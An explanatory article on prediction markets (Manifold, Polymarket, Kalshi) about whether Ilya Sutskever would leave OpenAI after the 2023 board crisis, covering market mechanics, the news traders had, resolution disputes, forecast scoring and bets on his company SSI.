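# Manifold markets on whether Ilya Sutskever would leave OpenAI after the 2023 board crisis

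## The November 2023 board crisis and how Manifold markets work

Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist, co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until May 2024. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Sutskever was calling for the board to resign. Altman came back, and it was unclear whether Sutskever would stay. Users of the website Manifold bet on the answer. Manifold hosts prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so a share's price can be read as the event's probability. Any user can create a market, and most trading uses a play money called mana, written Ṁ.

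### Sutskever's part in the firing

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation in 2023. The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Its announcement listed four directors: Sutskever, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of a Georgetown University research centre. Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and he told Altman the news, according to Fortune (2023). If the firing failed, the other three stood to lose a board seat, while Sutskever could end up working for Altman after dismissing him.

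Sutskever had helped the board oust Sam Altman, but the ouster failed over a weekend. On Monday 20 November he wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He also signed a staff letter that protested the ouster and threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest strategic shareholder, unless the whole board resigned. More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed by the time *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) was published.

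Altman set out the terms of his return in a message to staff, which Fortune (2023) dated to 29 November. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. In the version OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he harboured "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and that the two sides "are discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", but he specified no role or date. Other parts of the message were less warm. Altman listed seventeen members of the leadership team by first name, ending with "and many more", and Sutskever was not among them. Altman also said he would work on the research plan with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, although one might expect a chief scientist to run it.

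The new board also ordered a review of the crisis, and on 8 December 2023 it announced that it had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Anyone estimating that month whether Sutskever would leave therefore had to consider both a private negotiation over his job and an inquiry into events in which he was a central figure, neither of which had finished.

Sutskever gave his own account under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company and Altman. Sun (2025) reported on the testimony a month later in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, and a forum user posted the questions and answers as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. In the transcript, Sutskever confirms that he wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, at their request, accusing Altman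 on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He resisted the word "planning" because, for most of that time, a majority of the board was friendly to Altman and removal was not feasible. That changed after several board members left. Sutskever acknowledged that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people they concerned. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

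He repeated the core of this in court on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. That goes further than his deposition, in which he said he had considered removal for a year but gathered the screenshots only after the directors asked for them. Toner's evidence agrees with his about who began the effort. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns.

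Sutskever also explained his reversal in court, testifying that he had backed Altman's return to stop the company from being destroyed, a move he called a "Hail Mary", according to the Observer. He had been "very unhappy" that same weekend about a proposal to merge OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which the other directors liked better than he did. He had not changed his mind about Altman, whose conduct he still described in 2026 as "not conducive to any grand goal". Criticizing Altman went against Sutskever's own interests, since he still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. That makes his testimony more credible, even though he gave it long after the event and in a case about money.

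In late 2023, traders could reasonably read Sutskever's apology, his signature on the employee letter and Altman's friendly message as the start of a reconciliation. They had no sworn account of how long Sutskever had wanted Altman gone. Someone who knew that would have put the odds of Sutskever leaving higher.

### From question to resolution

To open a market, a user writes a question and resolution criteria, which define what counts as YES and by what date. The user also sets a closing date, when trading stops, and pays a fee in mana, which goes into a pool that other people can trade against. The fee was Ṁ100 in 2022, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*. Traders buy YES or NO shares. Each share pays Ṁ1 if its side wins and nothing if it loses, so at a price of 75% a YES share costs about Ṁ0.75. Traders can also sell before the market resolves, so someone who bought YES at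 30% can sell at 60% and keep the gain.

The creator of a Manifold market settles it in a step called resolution, which is separate from closing the market. According to the site's FAQ, "The creator is free to use their judgment." Manifold defends this rule by saying that it allows questions no neutral referee could settle, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Loose criteria make this discretion a problem, because a creator who asks whether somebody will "leave" a company may later have to decide whether a long unexplained absence or a move to an advisory post counts. The creator may also hold shares in the outcome, and Manifold even suggests betting on one's own market as a way to stick to a personal goal.

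Manifold's rules let moderators change a resolution if the creator admits a mistake or "blatantly misresolves the market", meaning that everyone agrees the result contradicts the criteria. Otherwise, an arguable resolution stands. A market can also resolve as N/A, which cancels it. Everyone gets their mana back, and traders who had sold at a profit lose that profit, which can push their balance below zero. In 2022 creators could choose N/A themselves, but Manifold has since reserved it for moderators and staff.

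### How one bet moves the price

A small market may go hours without two people wanting to trade at the same time. Manifold therefore uses an automated market maker, a formula that takes the other side of each trade and adjusts the price. Manifold introduced its current formula for two-outcome markets in March 2022, and a user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), confirms that it was still in use in October 2025. The same formula therefore applied throughout Sutskever's last months at OpenAI.

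The maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and every trade must leave this quantity unchanged:

y^p × n^(1−p) = k

Here p is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the opening price. The price of YES at any moment is

P = pn / (pn + (1−p)y)

The second formula follows from the first. Each mana bet creates one YES share and one NO share, since the pair is always worth exactly Ṁ1. A tiny bet of d mana on YES therefore adds d shares of each kind to the pool. To bring the quantity back to k, the maker has to give the bettor d × (pn + (1−p)y) / pn YES shares. Dividing the mana paid by the shares received gives P.

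The parameter p lets a creator choose the opening price without leaving shares unused. If p were fixed at 0.5, a creator with Ṁ100 who wanted to open at 33% could put 100 YES shares into the pool but only 50 NO shares, and the other 50 NO shares would go unused. With p set to one third, all 200 shares go into the pool and the market still opens at 33%.

For example, a market might open at 50%, with p = 0.5 and 100 shares each of YES and NO, about what the 2022 fee paid for. The rule then requires y × n to stay at 10,000. A trader bets Ṁ50 on YES.

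| Stage | YES in pool | NO in pool | y × n | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| The Ṁ50 becomes 50 YES and 50 NO | 150 | 150 | 22,500 | – |
| The maker pays out YES shares | 66.7 | 150 | 10,000 | 69% |

With 150 NO shares in the pool, the YES side has to fall to 10,000 / 150 = 66.7. The bettor receives the difference, 150 − 66.7 = 83.3 shares, at an average of Ṁ0.60 each. The new price is 150 / (150 + 66.7), or 69%. If the event happens the bettor collects Ṁ83.3, a profit of Ṁ33.3, and otherwise loses the Ṁ50. (This leaves out fees. The 2022 schedule would have taken about Ṁ1.50 and passed it to the creator.)

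So one person with Ṁ50 has moved the market from 50% to 69%. In a pool ten times as deep, the same bet would move the price only to 52.4%. New users now start with Ṁ1,000, twenty times that amount. The price can jump like this without any news, and a visitor who sees only the 69% cannot tell a well-informed bet from a whim.

If the true chance is still 50%, another trader can bring the price back to that level by spending Ṁ33.3 on NO. This buys 83.3 NO shares with an expected payout of Ṁ41.7, for an expected profit of about Ṁ8, but someone has to be looking at the market to make the trade. Limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a set price, can limit such errors in advance. If someone had left Ṁ20 on NO at 60%, the original bet would have raised the price only to 60%.

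Adding liquidity is harder for questions with several possible answers, such as where a person will work next. Manifold keeps a separate pool for each answer and fixes p at 0.5 in all of them, so some of the added liquidity is again wasted. In the 2025 post's example, adding Ṁ1,000 to a three-answer market priced at 80%, 10% and 10% raised the value of the pool by only Ṁ377. The post concludes that in many cases "users would be crazy to do it". The problem mattered less in 2023, when Manifold itself added liquidity for every trader who joined a market, so popular questions gained liquidity without users paying for it.

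### Whether to trust a play-money price

The usual argument for prediction markets is that the desire for profit makes them accurate. According to a FAQ on the blog Astral Codex Ten, if a market were consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could get rich by betting on the expert's opinion, and those bets would move the price towards it. This argument has some force on real-money markets such as Polymarket or Kalshi, where people trade in dollars or cryptocurrency. Manifold traders bet with mana, which does not convert to cash, so they cannot get rich this way.

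Traders are probably motivated by reputation instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* calls play money "a reputation system in disguise", because a large balance shows that its owner has been right before. Manifold gives a similar explanation, and cites sports betting and internal markets at firms like Google as evidence that play money can forecast. But the Google comparison makes a market about Sutskever look better informed than it was. Google's employees could know something about Google's projects, whereas hardly anyone on Manifold can have known what Altman and Sutskever were saying to each other. Using real money would not have given traders that information.

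Long deadlines can also keep a market's price too high. Suppose a market stands at 5% with six months to run, and a trader is sure the answer is NO. A NO share costs Ṁ0.95 and returns Ṁ1, a gain of about 5%, but the mana could have earned more elsewhere in those six months. Many traders will leave such a price alone even if they think it is too high. Manifold now lends users mana against their holdings partly to reduce this problem, but low prices on distant events may still be too high.

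Manifold publishes a running comparison of its prices with outcomes and presents it as proof that the site works. The comparison tests calibration, meaning that about 70% of all events priced at 70% should happen. This is a fair test of a site, but the figures are the company's own, and a site can be well calibrated while knowing little about individual cases. If one chief scientist in ten left his job each year, a site that gave every chief scientist a 10% chance of leaving would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict whether a particular one would leave. A site-wide average also mixes busy markets with ones that a single Ṁ50 bet can swing. For a question about one man's job, the number of traders and the depth of the pool are a better guide to how reliable the price is.

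## What traders expected from November 2023 to May 2024

In November 2023 Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. He and Jan Leike also led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up earlier that year to work on controlling AI smarter than people. Traders could bet on the board seat, the job and the team separately. The distinction mattered because Sutskever lost the board seat within days but kept the job for another six months.

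### The board seat, the job and the team

Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving before 2024?* (2023) had a contract for each of the four directors who fired Altman. Toner's contract opened on the evening of 20 November and closed on the morning of 22 November. An announcement of her departure was enough for a Yes, even if she formally left later. Kalshi settled Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as Yes and D'Angelo as No.

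Polymarket asked whether all four directors would be off the board by 26 November. Struct (2023), a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows 45 traders and about $45,000 in volume. D'Angelo stayed, so people who bought Yes lost their bets even if they had correctly expected Sutskever to leave the board.

Polymarket had a different contract, which paid out if Sutskever "remains in a full-time position with OpenAI" through 1 January 2024 and would settle as No immediately if he ended his affiliation before then. The rules relied on official statements from OpenAI or Sutskever, with credible news reports as a backup. The contract would therefore probably have resolved Yes even if he had stopped coming to the office, as long as nobody had declared that he had left.

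Struct lists 78 traders and 494 transactions for this contract, worth about $44,000 in total. In the last 25 trades, a Yes share cost between 89 and 99.9 cents. Traders were confident that Sutskever would still be at OpenAI at the new year, but the market was thin. One trader sold 600 Yes shares at 89 and 90 cents, while the trades listed on either side of those sales were at about 96 cents. The list doesn't date individual trades, so it is unclear whether the dip followed news or was just due to a large seller.

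On 4 December 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* that the markets expected Sutskever to stay in the longer term, even though he seemed to have misgivings about OpenAI and Altman probably had some about him. The next market he showed suggested that Sutskever would no longer lead Superalignment. "I'm confused by this; why wouldn't he?" Alexander asked.

Alexander displayed the markets as charts and gave no percentages in his text, so his post shows which way traders leaned on whether Sutskever would leave. No dated price for that market is available from December or the months that followed. Alexander also noticed that the chart for a market on Altman's position showed a gradual decline from October to late November, whereas on Manifold's own site the price had held steady and then collapsed on the day of the firing.

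The two forecasts that puzzled Alexander are compatible. Sutskever could not lead an OpenAI team without working at OpenAI, so for any given date, the chance that he led the team could not exceed the chance that he stayed. The difference is the chance that he stayed in some other role. That was plausible in early December, when Altman had said only that the two were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work. After trying to remove Altman, Sutskever might well have kept his title as chief scientist but lost his staff.

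The Manifold question *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* was about the end of 2024. It may not be the one Alexander saw. An account called mirrorbot created it as a mirror market, a copy of a question from another site that resolves the same way as the original. The original was on Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading shares.

The question would resolve YES if Sutskever was still the team's leader at the start of 1 January 2025. Leading meant having "a primary and active role" in guiding the team's direction, decisions and activities. It was also enough for OpenAI to describe his role as "leading", so he could have been absent for a year and still counted. Renaming the team would not matter if its core responsibilities stayed the same. Traders who bought NO were betting that he would lose the position and that credible sources would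 report it.

Manifold shows 124 traders and Ṁ33,000 in volume on this market. Alexander put the volume of the market on why Altman was fired at Ṁ1.7 million, about fifty times as much. The saved Manifold page shows a price of 5%, which may come from after Sutskever's departure. Metaculus' *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team* shows 1%, from 446 forecasters. Neither figure is dated, so neither should be read as a forecast from the winter. Manifold also had a market on where he would work if he took a new role in 2024, which Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists with 50 traders.

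### What the news told them

Metz (2024) wrote in *Sutskever leaving post at Openai* that Sutskever's eventual departure ended "months of speculation" in Silicon Valley. That speculation was based on few facts. In December, Business Insider's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever has become invisible at the company* reported that he was still in company systems such as Slack and that his drawings and paintings still decorated the place. The leadership had not officially addressed his future. The report also mentioned a smiling photo of him with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had been the first to quit in solidarity with Altman. The photo was a friendly sign, but it didn't show what Sutskever's job would be.

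Elon Musk publicly invited Sutskever to work for him that month. This should not have moved the price much, since traders lacked information about whether Sutskever wanted another employer, and nobody doubted that one of the best-known researchers in the field could find one.

A user commenting on Manifold's Superalignment market quoted Altman's January 2024 interview with Axios. Altman said he had no update on whether Sutskever was returning in a senior role, and that he "isn't sure on the exact status" of Sutskever's employment. Axios also described Sutskever as having "resigned in the wake of the board debacle", although he had given up only his board seat. A trader who read that literally might have thought he had already left OpenAI.

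One commenter asked how Altman could be unsure about something like this, and another suggested that it was a power play. The lawyers may simply have been still talking. Either way, Altman probably wouldn't have answered this way if he had already agreed on Sutskever's return, so the interview was bad news for traders who had bet on Sutskever staying.

The WilmerHale review ended in early March. According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the law firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's firing and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board. On Manifold's Superalignment market, a user called SirCryptomind bought Ṁ160 of NO and wrote "Sam is back on the board". The trader evidently thought that Altman's return weakened Sutskever's position.

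Altman told reporters that week, "I love Ilya. I think Ilya loves OpenAI," and said he hoped to work with him for many years. But in the written statement he posted about the new board, he thanked Murati and Brockman by name and left Sutskever out. Mowshowitz noticed the omission and thought the statement would have been the right place to make a conciliatory gesture. He also wrote that the longer Sutskever's position remained unresolved, the worse a sign it was.

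The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Mowshowitz quoted, estimated a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave OpenAI or take a clearly diminished role there by the end of the year, and a 75% chance for Murati. Gwern based this partly on the fact that Sutskever "remains in hiding and lawyered up". Gwern also cited Sutskever's lawyer, who had told the New York Times that his client did not approach the board about Altman. Gwern found this denial implausible and thought it was how someone on the losing side would behave. Toner later testified that Sutskever had come to her with his concerns, which suggests that Gwern was right to doubt the denial.

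Gwern's 90% is the clearest dated forecast from these months, but it would also have come true if Sutskever had stayed at OpenAI with a smaller team. It is closer to the question about Superalignment than to the one about leaving, and Gwern's probability for an outright exit could have been much lower.

Other safety staff were also leaving OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) lists William Saunders of the Superalignment team, who resigned on 15 February, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired on 11 April for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo quit on or before 18 April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Superalignment had only about twenty people six months before Sutskever left, and Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of his. These exits made Sutskever less likely to return to the team he had led, though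 they weren't direct evidence of his plans.

### Silence as evidence

In a thread called *Wheres Ilya?*, users of OpenAI's forum argued over what Sutskever's absence meant. One pointed out that nothing public suggested he had left, "so the reasonable thing to assume is that nothing has changed". Another had already objected, "Not many people you work with have just fired you, though."

The first user was right that Sutskever was still an OpenAI employee, and he remained one until May, but the argument is weaker as a forecast. If Altman and Sutskever had agreed that Sutskever would come back, announcing it would have calmed the staff and stopped the questions. Two sides negotiating an exit usually keep quiet until they have signed something. Silence was therefore more likely if he was leaving, and traders should have raised the odds of his departure as it continued.

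Silence about Sutskever's role was a reason to raise the odds of an exit, but how much to raise them depended on the date. By 4 December the silence had lasted less than two weeks, and working out a new role could easily take that long. The WilmerHale review then gave everyone a reason to say little, since a lawyer would have told Sutskever to keep quiet during an inquiry whether he planned to stay or go. The silence from December to early March is therefore fairly weak evidence of an exit. After the review, Altman was back on the board and the company was presenting the whole affair as finished, but there was still no word on what its chief scientist was doing, and it became hard to treat the silence as a mere lack of news.

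Traders could learn little from Altman's expressions of affection for Sutskever, because he spoke in much the same way whether Sutskever was staying or leaving. Altman expressed "zero ill will" in November and love in March, and he called Sutskever "a dear friend" when he announced on 14 May that they were parting ways (OpenAI, 2024).

### How a deadline moves the price

Although all this pointed towards an exit, the price of "Sutskever leaves by the end of 2024" could have fallen through the spring without anyone becoming more optimistic that he would stay, because each month that he stayed left less time for him to leave before the deadline.

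As an illustration, suppose that he had a steady 5% chance of leaving in any month. These are invented numbers and not Manifold prices. To still be at OpenAI after m months, he has to stay every time, which has a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance that he leaves before the deadline is therefore

1 − 0.95^m

At the start of December 2023 there were 13 months left, and 0.95^13 is about 0.51, so the chance of his leaving was 49%. The rest follows in the same way:

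| Date | Months left in 2024 | Chance of leaving by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of December 2023 | 13 | 49% |
| Mid-January 2024 | 11.5 | 45% |
| Start of March 2024 | 10 | 40% |
| Mid-May 2024 | 7.5 | 32% |

A chart of these numbers would look as if Sutskever and OpenAI were slowly reconciling, even though the monthly risk of his leaving never changes. If the price had instead held at 49% until the middle of May, traders would have had to believe that the risk had risen to about 8.5% a month.

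The same arithmetic can be used to compare prices across the sites. With a 5% monthly risk of Sutskever leaving, a Yes share in Polymarket's January contract should have cost about 95 cents at the start of December, which is within the range of the recorded trades. A trader could pay that and still see a 49% chance of his leaving by the end of 2024. Small differences on the short contract also imply large differences on the long one. At a monthly risk of 8%, the Polymarket share is worth only three cents less, but the chance of his leaving by the end of 2024 rises to 66%. A high price for his being there on New Year's Day was therefore weak evidence that he would stay for good.

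The table simplifies by assuming a steady risk. Sutskever was probably less likely to leave during the review, and more likely once it was over and both sides knew their positions. If so, the price should have fallen more slowly over the winter than the table shows, and a trader who saw it still falling at the same rate in April had reason to buy.

### What insiders could have added

Sutskever knew whether he wanted to stay, and his lawyer and some of OpenAI's executives presumably knew how the talks were going. If one of them had traded, the price might have reflected that knowledge instead of outsiders' guesses from photographs and interviews.

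The rules Kalshi displayed for the Toner contract banned trading by anyone with material non-public information and by employees of the organisations that served as sources for the outcome. OpenAI was one of those sources, so its staff were not allowed to trade on who would leave its board. The ban protects ordinary traders from losing money to someone who already knows the answer, but it also keeps that person's knowledge out of the price.

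Manifold's culture was more relaxed about insider trading. In the post where he discussed Sutskever, Alexander also described "rampant insider trading" on Manifold's dating site, where users bet on whether two people would go out together. In one market, the woman herself held all the YES shares. Her bet was useful to other users because she knew better than they did whether she was interested.

An OpenAI insider would have found it harder to convince other traders. The woman bet under her own name, but an anonymous account buying shares in Sutskever's departure would have looked like any other user with a hunch, and other traders might have bet the price back down. To keep the price up, the insider would have had to keep buying, at some risk to their career, to win play money. Sutskever had the best information, and he could also have decided the outcome after placing his bet.

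## The May 2024 departure, the resolutions and the bets on his next job

Sutskever ended the speculation on 14 May 2024 with a post on X: "After almost a decade, I have made the decision to leave OpenAI." He said he was moving to a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him and would share details "in due time", according to investingLive's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever is leaving the firm* (2024). The same day, OpenAI named its director of research, Jakub Pachocki, as the new chief scientist. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment with Sutskever, left within hours, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024).

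### His reasons for leaving

In his post, Sutskever gave no reason for leaving apart from the new project. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and praised Pachocki's research leadership, although his 2023 memo to the directors had accused Altman of pitting Pachocki against him. The friendly tone is weak evidence that he left on good terms. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had bound employees to agreements under which they would lose their vested shares if they criticized the company after leaving. If Sutskever had signed one, criticizing OpenAI could have cost him a great deal of money.

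Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he left because he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reports that he described the new company's purpose as "a new and different kind of research" and did not elaborate.

When Sutskever testified at trial in May 2026, he gave some background but no second reason for leaving. He said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". A lawyer for OpenAI said Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Greg Brockman since the firing, despite attempts to repair the relationship, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

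The vision explains why he started something new, but not why he couldn't pursue it at OpenAI, where he was chief scientist and had far more computing power than a startup would. The estrangement probably explains much of that. Traders could have guessed at the estrangement during the winter, but they couldn't have known about the vision.

### What counts as leaving

Judging by the question's wording, a market on whether Sutskever would leave OpenAI by the end of 2024 should have resolved YES on these facts, though this doesn't show how any market's creator resolved it. The exact date is harder to settle because the announcements gave no last day. OpenAI's headline said that Sutskever was "to leave", and Altman wrote that the two sides "are going to part ways". By the next morning, Moon (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* that he "has left".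 When a lawyer later suggested to Sutskever that he had resigned in May 2024, he said he didn't remember, but that it sounded "within the range".

A market with a December deadline could resolve without settling whether Sutskever left when he announced his departure or on his last day on the payroll, because he announced a rival company on 19 June. The creator of a market with a 31 May deadline might have had to choose between the two dates.

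Traders had this same argument in 2025 over Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. On 19 November he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The announcement came in 2025, but his last day was either just before or just after midnight on New Year's Eve, when several markets closed.

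Polymarket had already specified in its rules, which Struct reproduces, that an official announcement would count "regardless of when the announced departure takes effect". Yes last traded at 99.9 cents. Kalshi also went by the announcement and resolved YES, according to a commenter on Manifold's *LeCun to leave Meta in 2025*.

That Manifold market instead counted only his actual departure. One trader held YES on Kalshi and NO on Manifold, expecting to win both bets because they believed LeCun had announced his exit in 2025 and would leave in 2026. Anyone who compared the two prices without reading the rules would have wrongly concluded that traders on the two sites disagreed.

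Even the stricter rule was unclear about a departure at the turn of the year. Under the original criteria, the market would resolve NO if LeCun stayed "through the end of 2025", but under a later clarification it would resolve YES if he worked on 31 December and was gone on 1 January. The price was still 68% when commenters were asking for a resolution. By then, another Manifold market on his exit had resolved N/A after what one commenter called a "controversy".

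Traders had a similar dispute over LeCun's departure date in Manifold's *Will Yann LeCun remain chief AI scientist at Meta until 2026?* His LinkedIn profile listed the job until "Jan 2026". One trader said a friend at Meta had shown them an internal post giving 2 January as his last day, but would not publish the screenshot. Another asked what would happen if his pay stopped at 23:59 on 31 December.

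On 11 January 2026, with the price at 95% for LeCun having stayed, the creator accepted that the date alone might not justify a NO but leaned towards NO on other grounds. The criteria also covered LeCun being "very clearly superseded", and the creator thought that Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab, had superseded him months earlier. A trader objected that a market left open until the new year had to be about the date. The complaint seems fair, because if Zhao's promotion settled the question, the creator should have closed the market in 2025, before people put more mana on YES. The creator admitted to "really, really kicking myself" over the wording.

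### How the Superalignment question ended

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, so the question of whether he would still lead it in January 2025 was almost certain to resolve NO. OpenAI could in theory have rehired him and revived the team, but he had his own company by then. The description of the Manifold mirror encouraged trusted users to resolve it before Metaculus did if the answer was already clear.

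In December 2023, Scott Alexander was puzzled by the forecast that Sutskever would stay at OpenAI but not lead Superalignment. That forecast was half right. Sutskever stopped leading the team because he left the company, not because Altman gave him a smaller role.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast therefore scores (1 − p)² after a YES and p² after a NO. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

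Squaring the gap rewards honesty. Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p. The average score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the event, so the forecaster minimizes the penalty by reporting what they believe (p = q), which makes the first term zero. Some penalty still remains: someone who correctly gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25.

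The table scores two real forecasts made before May 2024: Gwern's from March and the lowest trade that Struct lists for Polymarket's January contract. The other rows are examples, including two from the earlier illustration of a steady 5% monthly risk that Sutskever would leave.

| Forecast | Type | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern, March 2024: leaves or is diminished in 2024 | Real | 90% | 0.01 |
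| Polymarket, lowest listed trade: still there on 1 January 2024 | Real | 89% | 0.01 |
| Leaves by the end of 2024 | Example | 30% | 0.49 |
| Leaves by the end of 2024 | Example | 80% | 0.04 |
| Leaves by the end of 2024, at the start of December 2023 | Example, 5% monthly risk | 49% | 0.26 |
| Leaves by the end of 2024, in mid-May 2024 | Example, 5% monthly risk | 32% | 0.46 |

Gwern's score is excellent, even allowing for the broad wording. The Polymarket traders did about as well, but their question was much easier because they only had to predict that nothing official would happen for a few weeks.

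In the last two rows of that illustration, the forecaster's score got worse as the deadline approached and was worst just before Sutskever left, even though 49% and 32% were both the right answer on their dates. A forecaster who ignored the calendar and stayed at 49% would have scored better. Good reasoning can therefore lead to a worse score just before the event, so it helps to know when a forecaster gave a number as well as what it was.

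For that reason the undated prices on Superalignment earn little credit, although Manifold's 5% would score 0.0025 and the 1% on Metaculus 0.0001.

### Bets on where he would go

Manifold users had also been betting on Sutskever's next employer. Manifold's *Markets by Ryan* lists "If Ilya Sutskever takes on a new role in 2024, where will it be?" as resolved. A question like this normally has to be cancelled if the condition fails, but Sutskever met it in June by starting a company. Going by the question, the winner should have been an answer that covered a new company of his own, or a catch-all such as "Other", and the established AI companies should have lost.

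On Polymarket the money was real but the deadline was very short. After the announcement of 14 May the site opened a group of contracts on what he would announce by 31 May, of which only one could pay out:

| What he would announce by 31 May | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Joining or founding a new organization | 24 | $5,000 |
| Joining Google | 56 | $12,000 |
| Joining xAI or X, both Elon Musk's | 34 | $13,000 |
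| Joining Apple | 29 | $4,000 |
| No plans, or nothing that involved an organization | 97 | $11,000 |

The rules for the last contract gave "building a cabin in the woods" as an example of a plan without an organization. Sutskever announced nothing by the deadline, so that contract won, and Struct shows its final trades at 99.9 cents. Orrery's *Will Ilya join Google?* lists the Google contract as resolved NO.

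Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) on 19 June, nineteen days after the deadline for bets on a new company. According to Struct, one trader had paid $3.20 for 100 Yes shares in that contract, which would have been worth $100 if the announcement had come by 31 May. The trader was right about what Sutskever would do but lost the whole stake. Someone with no idea of his plans could have won by taking "in due time" to mean that he would not announce them by the deadline.

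The prices still give some indication of what people expected. At some point one trader sold 117.46 Yes shares in each of three contracts, at 1.2 cents for a new company, 0.8 cents for xAI and 0.5 cents for Google. The identical amounts suggest that the sales happened close together. If so, the three prices add up to 2.5 cents, and the new company accounts for 48% of that. Traders who thought that one of these three announcements would come in time therefore gave a new company about even odds. This estimate is fragile because the largest of the three sales was worth $1.41, and hardly anyone bothers to correct prices this close to zero.

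### "Public company" and other arguments

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led Apple's AI efforts, and Daniel Levy, an AI researcher and investor, according to Wikipedia's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*. The news set off an argument on Manifold's *What will be true of Ilya Sutskever's 'next project'?*, a market with 203 traders. Users could add their own answers, and several could be true at once, so the probabilities did not have to add up to 100%.

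One answer was "It will be a public company (for profit)". A trader thought this was "a clear yes", since Sutskever had just announced SSI, a for-profit company. Others replied that "public" meant listed on a stock exchange, which SSI was not. According to one comment, the price had reached 99%. A user then placed a standing order for Ṁ1,000 of NO at 30%, and the price later fell to 4%. Nothing about SSI had changed in between. Some traders had misread the phrase, and one blamed lack of sleep.

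Even with the definition settled, there was no set date for deciding the answer. SSI might go public in 2030, and one user pointed out that in the worst case everyone would have to wait until the company shut down. Another proposed judging the project as it stood at the time, arguing that otherwise "It will be at Google" could not have resolved NO either, since Google might buy the company one day.

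The answer "It will be a nonprofit" was at 8%, after one trader bought Ṁ20 of it, reasoning that many research startups are nonprofits. Another user correctly said that "for-profit" and "non-profit" should exclude each other, but both answers could also be wrong. SSI is a private company with outside investors, so it is neither publicly listed nor a nonprofit.

The definition of "executive" also caused confusion. Traders had put a 71% chance on a former OpenAI executive or board member working with Sutskever on the project. One of them had bought shares assuming that Leike would qualify, then learned that he would not. Leike had described himself as a researcher who co-led Superalignment, and the market's creator did not consider that an executive role.

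### Markets on Safe Superintelligence

On the day Sutskever announced SSI, mr_mino opened the Manifold market *What will be true of the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI)*. One answer was that at least one of the three founders would leave by the end of 2025. It traded at 59% at one time and 40% at another. Gross, one of the three, left for Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried and failed to buy SSI, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. That made the answer YES by its wording, which gives the two prices Brier scores of 0.17 and 0.36.

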